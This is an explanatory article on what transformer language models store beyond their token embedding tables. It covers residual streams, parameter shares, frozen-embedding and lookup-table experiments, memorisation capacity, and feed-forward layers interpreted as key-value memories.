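# What language models encode beyond token embeddings

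## Token embeddings and the other places a model can hold information

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Because the network computes with numbers, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, from a table with one row per token. This vector is the token embedding. Tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors, so many accounts treat the table as the place where a model keeps its knowledge of words and of the world.

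Looking up token embeddings is one of many steps in a language model's computation, and in most large models the embedding table makes up a small part of the weights. Researchers have studied what else a model holds by training models with altered tables, reading and editing the weights of later layers, and decoding the vectors that pass between layers. They have also swapped parts of those vectors between inputs to test for internal variables, an approach called causal abstraction. Understanding this work requires knowing how a transformer is structured and distinguishing between at least three meanings of "embedding".

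### One sentence through a transformer

An example is GPT-2 small processing the sentence "The boat reached the bank." Researchers still like this early OpenAI model because it is open and fits on a laptop. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers, and 12 layers.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens and gives each one its number in the vocabulary. A word's token includes any space before it, so the same word can have two rows in the embedding table. For example, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space.

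Then comes the lookup. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the table as a matrix W_E with one row per vocabulary entry; the embedding of a token is its row, and the neighbouring tokens have no influence on it. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum of the two is what *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their* (2025) describes as the initial residual stream. (Many newer models deal with position inside the attention layers instead.)

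After the embedding step, the model keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

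Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. For position i, a head computes a weight a_ij for each position j up to and including i, multiplies each vector x_j by a matrix W_OV, and adds the weighted sum Σ a_ij x_j W_OV to the residual stream at position i, which moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward part computes g(x W_in) W_out, where g is a non-linear function, for one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret those two matrices as the keys and values of a memory. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that feed-forward layers process each position separately, attention heads read from the current and earlier positions, and the residual stream is the only channel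 between components.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final scores are also a sum. Ignoring the normalisation steps, GPT-2 small's scores are the sum of 144 contributions from attention heads, 12 from feed-forward layers and one from the starting vector. Elhage and colleagues studied the starting vector's contribution by itself, in a transformer with no layers. Such a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. In full models, they found that this contribution still helps predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The bigram limit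 applies only to the embedding's direct effect, because the embedding also feeds every later component.

In "The boat reached the bank" and "The money reached the bank", the token "bank" is the same and stands in the same position, so the model starts from the same 768 numbers for it in both sentences. Any distinction the model makes between a riverbank and a financial institution must therefore arise after the lookup. The sentences differ only in their second token, and information about that token can reach the position of "bank" only through attention. Until it does, a feed-forward layer at that position can't respond differently to the two sentences.

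In GPT-2, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "bank" are therefore identical in every layer for "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was insolvent", since the text up to that word is the same. If the model distinguishes the two senses at all, it does so at a later position. Looking for the model's representation of the word "bank" thus requires choosing a position in the sentence as well as a layer.

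### Three things called embeddings

People use "embedding" for the rows of the input table, for the context-dependent vectors inside the network, and for the single vector per text that companies sell for search. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that contains all three. The model looks up each token in a table to get what the paper calls an input token embedding, which has 512 numbers. A 24-layer transformer turns these into "output token embeddings", one per token, which depend on context. The model then averages the output embeddings over the whole input, maps the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length one. This final vector goes into a search index.

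A search vector is the output of a whole network with its own training. Part of EmbeddingGemma 2's training pushed the vector of a query towards the vector of a passage that answers it and away from the vectors of other passages. If a search vector captures the gist of a paragraph, that is a result of the model's 24 layers and training objective, and it isn't evidence of what the token embedding table holds.

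The confusion between the embedding table and the hidden states is older and harder to avoid. Elhage and colleagues note that residual stream vectors are "often called" the embedding, and they object because the stream at one position often carries information about other tokens. The Hugging Face library adds to the confusion by returning the output of the embedding step as the first of 13 hidden-state arrays for GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Geva and colleagues use "output embedding matrix" for the unembedding matrix, which is different from EmbeddingGemma's output token embeddings. Below, "token embedding" means a row of the input table, and "hidden state" means a vector that depends on context.

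### How the table came to look like a store of meaning

The habit of looking for meaning in a table of vectors comes from models that contained little else. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near one another. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Analogies like this became the standard demonstration that a table of numbers could hold relations between concepts.

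A few years later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted a psychological test to word vectors. The original test times how fast people pair flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their version measured how close the words' vectors were, and it reproduced the human pattern for flowers and insects along with several social stereotypes. This gave researchers a way to infer the attitudes expressed in a corpus from its word vectors.

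All of this was reasonable for word2vec. The method has no stack of layers, and users kept only the trained table, so all they retained of what the model had learned about a word was in that word's row. Elhage and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg that gives a mathematical reason why such rows carry meaning: many early word embeddings amount to factorising a matrix of log-likelihoods, which makes them a compressed record of which words occur together. A transformer has a table of the same shape, but interpreting it the same way also requires assuming that the layers above mainly pass along what the table holds.

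The embedding table of a modern model already holds a lot of information. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studied how Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 46 layers, arranges emotions relative to one another, using hidden states at layer 31 on 205,200 short stories. As a baseline, the study looked up the fixed embeddings of the tokens in the same stories, without running the network. The similarity structure among emotions in this baseline correlated at 0.882 with the structure at layer 31, close to the average of 0.887 for the hidden states of the first dozen layers. One signal was much weaker in the table, with a correlation of 0.179 there and 0.668 at layer 31.

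Stories about grief use different words from stories about joy, and fixed vectors pooled over many thousands of stories are enough to pick up that difference, so I would not take the 0.882 as evidence that the table understands the stories. The same pooling cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Still, the result shows that a neat emotional geometry found deep in a network may not be due to the depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream at the first layer as encoding "little more than the identity of the current token". That is consistent with the emotion result, because a word's identity is already informative about which words tend to appear near it.

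### Counting the weights

In GPT-2 small, the token embedding table holds 31% of the weights and the feed-forward layers hold 46%. The table has 50,257 × 768 = 38.6 million weights. Each feed-forward layer has two matrices of 768 × 3,072, which makes 56.6 million weights over 12 layers. The attention matrices have 28.3 million. With the position vectors and a small number of other parameters, the total is about 124 million. Geva and colleagues' often-repeated figure of two-thirds for feed-forward layers is correct if the embedding table is excluded. GPT-2 also uses the embedding table as its unembedding matrix.

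The share falls quickly with size, for a simple reason. With a vocabulary of V tokens and vectors of width d, the table has V × d weights. A standard layer has about 12 × d² of them, 4d² for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward part. With L layers the table's share is therefore roughly

V / (V + 12 × L × d)

and both L and d grow as models grow, while V changes much less. The totals in NVIDIA's *GPT-2* documentation allow the calculation for the whole GPT-2 family. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists embedding weights and other weights separately for Google's newer open models; the Gemma totals here leave out the image and audio encoders and an auxiliary module that speeds up decoding.

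| Model | Input table | All weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 38.6M | 124M | 31% |
| GPT-2 medium | 51.5M | 355M | 14% |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3M | 774M | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80.4M | 1.5B | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.0B | 11.9B | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.4B | 30.7B | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.93B | 1.6T | 0.06% |

Gemma 4 12B is about eight times the size of GPT-2 XL, but token embeddings make up a larger share of its parameters because its vocabulary has 262,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-2's.

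The last row describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open mixture-of-experts model from 2026. Each layer holds many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 61 layers, vectors of width 7,168, and 385 experts per layer with an inner width of 3,072. Each expert has three matrices (one more than in GPT-2, for a gate), so it has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 66 million weights. The experts in all layers together have 1.55 trillion weights, about 97% of the model. A copy of the configuration file that a user posted on Hugging Face gives the exact vocabulary size as 129,280, so the input table has 0.93 billion weights. The unembedding matrix is separate here and equally large, and the two together make up a little over 0.1% of the model.

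The model uses 49 billion weights per token, even though most of its experts are inactive at any moment. By the same arithmetic, 28 billion of those weights belong to feed-forward layers. The model uses one row of 7,168 numbers from the input table for each token.

The two smallest Gemma 4 models are an exception to the trend. They have per-layer embeddings, extra tables that supply another vector for each token at every layer. With these included, embeddings make up 59% of the weights of the smallest model and 47% of the next. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for one version, in which a vector looked up for the token replaces one of the three matrix products in the feed-forward layer. The model then multiplies this vector, number by number, by a gate computed from the hidden state. The vector is the same in every context, like a row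 of the input table, but its effect depends on context, so I don't think there is a clean answer to whether such weights belong to "the embeddings" or to "the feed-forward layer". EmbeddingGemma 2's developers dropped the extra lookup table, computed the per-layer vectors from the ordinary input embeddings instead, and found that the model got better.

A parameter count measures capacity, so it doesn't show what training has stored in the weights. A small embedding table could in principle hold something the rest of the network needs. But in a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the table makes up a thousandth of the weights, it can't hold most of what the model has memorised unless nearly all the other weights are idle.

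### Weights, hidden states, and three kinds of claim

A model can hold information in its weights or in its hidden states. Once training ends, the weights are the same for every input. If a model completes "The capital of France is" correctly with no further help, it must have the answer in its weights in some form. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. If a user writes "my sister's name is Ana" and the model uses the name two paragraphs later, the name was in the hidden states at earlier positions, where attention could retrieve it. For a text of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small computes about 10 million hidden-state values, counting one vector per position for the embedding step and for each layer. The embedding lookup connects the two kinds of storage by copying a row of weights unchanged into the residual stream.

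There seems to be plenty of room in the stream for things other than the token itself. Elhage and colleagues looked at which directions of the vector space the input and output tables occupy, and in wide models found both concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The remaining dimensions are free for the layers to use. (They report this in passing and without figures, so it is a hint about capacity more than a measurement.)

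Most disputes about what a model "encodes" come from confusing claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that information is present, meaning that someone could recover it from the model's internal state. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. For example, one could collect hidden states at "bank" from a few thousand sentences, label each as river or money, train a probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers then try to interpret each direction.

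A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a pond. If someone threw in block letters that spell a word, a person with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Showing that a model uses information requires changing a weight or an internal state and observing the effect on the output. In the "bank" example, one might replace the hidden state at "bank" in the boat sentence with the one from the money sentence, then check whether the model's next words turn to loans and branches. If they do, something in that vector affects the model's next words. It may not be what the probe found, because the swap replaces all 768 numbers at once.

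Showing that information is located in a particular place is harder still, and it requires comparisons. An intervention at layer 6 may change the output because layer 6 computes the sense of "bank", or because an earlier layer computed it and layer 6 only passes it on. The residual stream adds to the difficulty because anything a layer writes stays readable in later layers until something removes it, so a probe that succeeds at layer 10 might be picking up what layer 3 wrote. To locate the information, one has to show that the same intervention fails, or at least works much less well, in other layers, at other positions in the sentence, and in the weights as well as the states.

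## Training experiments that control what embeddings can hold

Training two otherwise identical models, one with a restricted embedding table and one without, provides the kind of comparison needed to work out where information is stored. The strictest version fixes the table before training, using vectors unrelated to meaning, so that only the rest of the network can learn. Other researchers have given models huge extra tables to see what training stores in them. Researchers have also measured how many bits a weight can store, which limits how much any table could hold.

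### Freezing the input table

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made an embedding table out of pictures of the tokens. He drew each token in a standard font, with the letters of longer tokens side by side, and scaled every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. A fixed linear transformation turned the 1,024 pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and these vectors stayed the same throughout training. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens of multilingual text and question-answer data. For the main comparisons, he also trained matching models with an ordinary trainable embedding table.

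The frozen embeddings, made from pictures of tokens, group tokens mostly by length, because a long token squeezed into a square has denser pixels. "Cat" should therefore be closer to "car" than to "kitten". Even so, the 0.5-billion-parameter model with frozen embeddings had almost the same loss curve as its counterpart with trainable embeddings.

The curves support only the conclusion that, at this scale, a transformer can learn to predict text about as well without adjusting any input vector. Whatever the frozen model learned about the meaning of "cat" must therefore be in weights outside the input table. The curves don't show that an ordinary model's input table holds no information about meaning. In Bochkov's plot of the trained table of Mistral Nemo, an open model, numbers, professions and animals each cluster somewhat. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it could hide worse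 predictions for rare words.

He also claims that a trainable table harms reasoning because it has to represent both a token's form and its meaning. His evidence is MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question, where the frozen model scored 22.29% and its twin 11.37%. Guessing gives 25%, so neither score shows any knowledge. Guessing among four letters would rarely score as low as 11%, so the scoring most likely counted many outputs as invalid answers. If so, the gap reflects how well the models kept to the answer format.

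Other results in the paper also count against the claim. Two other models had frozen picture vectors but used Mistral Nemo's tokenizer. They scored 8.0% and 5.1% on the astronomy questions, while the three models with trainable tables scored between 9.9% and 15.2%. If trainable tables caused the low scores, these two frozen models should have done better.

A frozen table still identifies tokens, since each has its own vector and later layers can learn what to do with it. Bochkov tested this by replacing the pictures with random black-and-white noise. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The pictures carried some information about meaning because they showed spelling, and related words such as "walk" and "walked" are spelled alike. The noise carried none, so that run is clearer evidence that later layers can learn to use vectors that only identify tokens.

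*An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks* (2017) describes an English–Czech translation network that scored 8.46 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, with fixed random word vectors and 9.81 when training could adjust them. With fixed word2vec vectors, which encode information about word meaning, it scored 8.71, only slightly better than with fixed random ones.

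### The same test at a larger scale

The follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), is more careful and has a different outcome. It replaced each embedding with the token's number in the vocabulary, written in binary. Sixteen binary digits are enough for the vocabulary's 49,152 tokens, and repeating them 128 times fills the 2,048 numbers that the network takes as input for each token. Tokens 40,000 and 40,001 differ in one of the 16 digits, whatever words they stand for.

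He trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion next-token predictions each. One used a learned embedding table. The other four used the plain code, a scrambled code, the plain code with an extra layer, and a code rescaled to the usual size of an embedding.

| Test | Guessing | Four fixed-code models | Learned table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation) | 25% | 51.4–53.3% | 57.8% |
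| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 70.5–71.5% | 72.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 60.7–64.4% | 66.0% |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | near 0 | 42.3–44.5% | 47.7% |

The fixed-code models learned a lot, but the model with the learned table did better on all four tests. On HellaSwag, it reached 54.2% after 48 billion predictions, more than any fixed-code model reached after 100 billion. The MMLU advantage reported in the 2025 paper did not reappear. All five models scored near chance on MMLU, and Bochkov himself now calls similar scores on such a test weak evidence.

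Some of the performance lost by freezing embeddings comes from poor scaling. A plain code with eight ones has length 32 when it enters the residual stream, compared with about 0.9 after rescaling. Rescaling alone recovered 1.8 of the 5 points that the plain code lost on LAMBADA. The extra layer replaced about two-thirds of the weights removed with the embedding table, but that model was still almost 5 points behind on HellaSwag.

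Each large model was trained only once. In a smaller study with three runs per design, the plain code had slightly lower perplexity than the learned table (2.36 against 2.44; lower is better), but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The advantage of a learned table may depend on model size, training data or the choice of test, and these experiments don't separate the three.

Fixed codes also remove learned word vectors only from the input. All five large models kept a trainable unembedding matrix at the output, with 100.7 million weights and one vector per token. The output vectors seem to matter more. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) reports that freezing random output vectors hurt performance dramatically, while freezing random input vectors hurt it modestly.

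The first layers could also rebuild an embedding table. A feed-forward layer that receives the code for "cat" can learn to output a vector close to the one it outputs for "kitten", without using context. The layer's weights would then store the meaning instead of the original table, but that meaning would still belong to single tokens. Benchmark scores can't distinguish a model that does this from one that works out meaning only in context.

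### Information about who did what to whom

The embedding table gives each token the same vector regardless of word order, so it can't record who bit whom in "the dog bit the man". In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether transformer layers learn to encode this information from next-token prediction alone.

The researchers trained four small models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model then read a question such as "Who took a walk?", a separator token and a sentence, and a simple linear output had to mark where the answer starts and ends. They used F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, to score the overlap with the correct answer. In the main test, they froze the trained layers and let the linear output and the token embeddings adapt to the task. As a baseline, they did the same with randomly initialised layers.

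Trained layers beat random ones by 12 to 19 points. But the embeddings had adapted in both cases, so a stricter version froze the whole embedding table except the separator's vector, which stayed trainable because the models had never seen that token used as a separator. Each condition used five random seeds.

| Weights outside the embeddings | Gain over random layers, embeddings adapt | Gain, only the separator adapts |
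|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 12.1 | −0.5 (p = 0.38) |
| 3.2M | 14.3 | +0.5 (p = 0.59) |
| 18.9M | 18.1 | +2.7 (p = 0.004) |
| 56.7M | 18.6 | +3.6 (p = 0.002) |

In the two larger models, the layers hold some information about roles that doesn't depend on adjusting the embedding table. This effect is at most about a fifth of the main result, and the two smaller models don't show it. The embeddings alone don't explain the rest, because random layers with adaptable embeddings stayed at around 25 points. The large gain requires both trained layers and an embedding table that can adapt to present the task to them in a usable form.

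The strict test may also be too hard, since a single vector has to specify the task for the network. In a separate check, Griffiths and Musolesi trained linear outputs on each layer of the unmodified models and found role information at all four sizes. The embedding step stayed about 10 points below the later layers throughout training. That is consistent with the sentence example, because fixed vectors can still support guesses. The word "yesterday", for instance, usually answers "when".

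### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on biographies of invented people. A program draws each person's attributes at random, so the amount of information to learn can be calculated exactly. There are 2 genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers to draw from. That makes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person (the base-2 logarithm), of which the birth date accounts for 16. The biographies also name a city of work, which adds no information because the employer determines it.

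The model must also learn which names exist. The program draws N names from N₀ = 160 million possible ones, at a cost of log₂(N₀/N) bits per person, or 4 bits for ten million people. The authors then subtract what the model failed to learn. With S₀ for the number of attribute combinations and P for the number of parameters, the stored bits per parameter are

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

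Here p₁ is the model's average loss on names and p₂ is its average loss on attribute values. For a perfect model, e^p₁ equals N and e^p₂ equals 1, which gives the full count. If a model typically assigns a person's true attributes a combined probability of one in eight, the count for each person falls by 3 bits to 44.6. Words such as "was born on" aren't counted.

GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters peaked at about 2 bits of stored factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and no model exceeded 2.3 bits. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about ten million people takes roughly 260 million parameters.

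A model can't answer questions about the people from the input table alone. Each name has three parts, drawn from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000. With ten million people, even a name part from the longest list belongs to about 10,000 of them, whose attributes come to 476,000 bits. A GPT-2 small embedding has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. To give one person's birthday, a model first has to combine the parts of the name, which it can only do after the lookup.

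Allen-Zhu and Li also shrank or removed the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts because they can work like a key-value memory. When models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, those with no feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the attention weights evidently store facts as well. These models hold less in total because they have fewer parameters. When models saw each fact only 100 times, removing all feed-forward layers cut the bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, while shrinking the layers to a quarter of their size had almost no effect. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to help models learn facts more quickly.

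A second measurement gives a higher figure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The trained model's probabilities determine how short a compressed version of the data could be, and the stored information is the original size minus the compressed size:

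stored bits = N × 64 × log₂(2,048) − code length under the model

As the data set grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. The most each model stored was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model listed, with 6.9 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. The per-parameter figure is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

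The two studies count different things. The biography figure excludes the capacity a model uses for English sentences and for the lists of cities and universities, while the random-string figure counts every token. The studies differ even more in the amount of training. Morris and colleagues showed their models about 2 billion strings in all, so with 36,000 distinct strings, each appeared more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for a biographical fact. With 8 million distinct strings, each appeared about 250 times, and the model stored a little over half as much information as usual.

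(They write that the 2-bit figure came from quantisation, the practice of rounding weights to fewer digits. In fact Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and used quantisation as a later check, finding that rounding to 8 bits did no noticeable harm.)

A third result suggests that the number of bits a model can store per parameter is not a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and gives only about 0.8 bits per parameter. An order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to compare parts of a model. At 2 bits per weight, the input table of Gemma 4 31B could hold about 3 billion bits and the whole model about 61 billion.

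That comparison assumes that a weight in the embedding table can store as much as any other weight, and the random-string models give some support for this. In the smallest model, which has vectors of 32 numbers, the table contains 65,536 of about 80,400 weights (82%), and the model stored 3.9 bits per parameter. In the 6.9-million-parameter model, the table contains only 8% of the weights, and the model stored 3.7 bits per parameter. The parameter counts only add up if the table is also used as the unembedding matrix, so some of this storage may come from its use at the output. Still, embedding weights can clearly memorise data when trained to.

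### Tables that store knowledge on purpose

Some designers now want to store more knowledge in lookup tables to keep costs down, since a model reads only a few rows per token however large the table is. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) points out that such a table can in principle sit in ordinary computer memory instead of on expensive accelerator chips.

The most thorough test is Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at Peking University and DeepSeek. Their complaint about ordinary transformers is that these spend several early layers assembling a fixed phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" every time it occurs. Engram looks up short token sequences instead:

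1. It merges tokens that differ only in ways such as capitalisation or a leading space, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. At each position it takes the last two tokens as one key and the last three as another.
3. Eight hash functions per key turn the sequence into row numbers. A hash function is a fixed calculation, so unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row, but they rarely do so in all eight tables.
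4. It joins the rows into one vector e and compares this with the current hidden state h.

The comparison produces a gate between 0 and 1,

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

where W_K is a learned matrix, d is the width of the vectors and σ squeezes any number into that range. The model multiplies a second projection of e by α and, after a light smoothing over nearby positions, adds the result to the residual stream. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and little gets through. In the published examples the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

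Some names are longer than the three tokens that the longest key can hold. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the longest key ending at "Wales" covers "Princess of Wales" but leaves out "Diana". The table can therefore supply the title, but the model can only identify which princess the text means through attention.

Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens, with the same amount of computation per token. One has 72 selectable experts per layer. The other has 55 and uses the 5.7 billion parameters this saves for Engram tables at layers 2 and 15.

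| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

The gains are largest on reasoning and almost zero on PopQA, which is surprising for a knowledge store. The authors attribute this to lookup relieving the early layers of routine work. As evidence, they report that hidden states at the ends of names in layer 5 of the Engram model are most similar to those in about layer 12 of the other model.

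Cheng and colleagues also switched the tables off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their previous level, with TriviaQA the lowest, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. They conclude that the tables are the primary repository of the model's factual knowledge. Some of the damage may have occurred because the remaining layers had never run without the tables, a mismatch they acknowledge. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of test suggests that facts depend on the tables in particular.

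The model without tables answers nearly as many trivia questions as the model with them, 48.8% against 50.7%, and it can only have the answers in its experts, attention weights and ordinary embeddings. Similar training on the same text produced similar knowledge in different places, depending on what storage the designers provided, so no particular part of a transformer has to hold the facts.

Other experiments in the paper indicate what makes a table useful. In smaller models, loss was lowest when tables got 20% to 25% of the spare weights, which are those a model leaves unused on a given token. Loss rose when tables got more than that, because a lookup can't replace computation that depends on context. Removing the gate was among the most harmful changes. A single table worked best at layer 2, apparently because one round of attention gives the gate enough context to filter the table's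 output.

The per-layer embeddings in the smallest Gemma 4 models use single tokens as keys, and their effect likewise depends on the hidden state. *L³* (2026) similarly gives each token a set of vectors inside the later layers, and the hidden state determines how to mix them. This design outperformed ordinary and mixture-of-experts models that used the same amount of computation.

An ordinary input table has single tokens as keys and no gate, since the model adds its rows before any context is available. Longer keys help even at the input. OverEncoding, an earlier design that Cheng and colleagues used as a baseline, averages vectors for short token sequences into the input embedding. Its loss fell as the tables grew, though less than Engram's did with the same amount of memory.

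## Feed-forward layers read as keys and values

Engram adds a lookup table to a transformer. An ordinary feed-forward layer has no such table, but its two weight matrices perform a calculation that resembles a lookup. Geva and colleagues used this resemblance to study what text activates each part of a feed-forward layer and which words each part makes more likely. Their evidence about the activating text covers every layer of the model they studied, but their evidence about the words is good only for the upper layers. Most later work on reading feed-forward weights deals with that gap.

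### From two matrices to a memory

Geva and colleagues write the feed-forward layer, leaving out bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the vector that enters the layer at one position, with d numbers. K and V are the layer's two weight matrices. Each has d_m rows of d numbers, and in GPT-2 small there are 3,072 rows. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives one number for each row of K. This is the dot product x · k_i, which is large when x points in a similar direction to row k_i.
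2. The function f changes each of these numbers separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The result is m_i = f(x · k_i).
3. Multiplying these results by V adds up the rows of V, with m_i as the weight of row v_i.

The layer's output is therefore

FF(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n, with n = d_m

The rows of K are the keys, the rows of V are the values, and m_i is the memory coefficient. Many researchers call each key-value pair a neuron.

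Some earlier neural networks had a memory of this kind by design. They computed the coefficients with a softmax, p_i = exp(x · k_i) / Σ_j exp(x · k_j), so the coefficients add up to one and a better match with one key lowers the other coefficients. In a feed-forward layer, each coefficient depends only on its own key. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) reports that the inventors of the transformer pointed out the similarity in 2017.

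For example, let x = (1, 1) and the keys be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are 1, 1 and −1, so ReLU gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0, and the third memory adds nothing. A softmax would give 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Doubling x doubles the output of the feed-forward layer but only changes the softmax coefficients to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01.

Suppose the unembedding matrix turns the first value into scores of 3, 2 and 0 for the words "river", "bank" and "money", and the second value into scores of 0, 2 and 3. The layer adds the two values, so their scores also add, giving 3, 4 and 3. "Bank" now has the highest score, although "river" scores highest for the first value and "money" for the second. The layer's top-scoring word can therefore differ from the top-scoring word of every active memory.

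The formula holds for any weights, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that a layer has stored anything. Irie and colleagues make this point sharper with an older result. If gradient descent has trained a linear layer with weights W on inputs x_1 to x_T, then its output for a new input x is exactly

W x = W_0 x + Σ_t e_t (x_t · x)

where W_0 is the matrix before training and e_t is the error signal for input x_t, scaled by the learning rate. In this form, the keys are all the inputs that the layer received during training. The same layer thus has more than one description as a memory, and this one has billions of entries if the training was long.

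The function f is a reason to study a feed-forward layer through the individual rows of K and V. In a purely linear layer, one could mix the keys and adjust the values to compensate without changing the output. ReLU acts on each coefficient separately, so most such mixing would change the output. Each row is therefore a real unit of the computation, though a person may still see no pattern in what it does.

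### What activates the keys

Geva and colleagues looked for such patterns in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 4,096 keys per layer, or 65,536 in all, and they sampled ten from each layer.

For each of these 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. The prefixes of "The boat sank", for example, are "The", "The boat" and the whole sentence. They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and gave them to graduate students in language processing, one student per key. The students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if it involved wording, such as the same last word, and semantic if it involved a topic.

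The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. For example, one key in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 responds to military text that ends in "base" or "bases". A key in layer 13 responds to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows.

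Shallow patterns dominate in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones are more common from layer 10 upwards. Geva and colleagues also ran a second experiment that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. For each of 1,600 keys, they removed a single token from the top 50 prefixes and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers. That fits the labels, because a key that responds to a topic should still respond when one word is missing.

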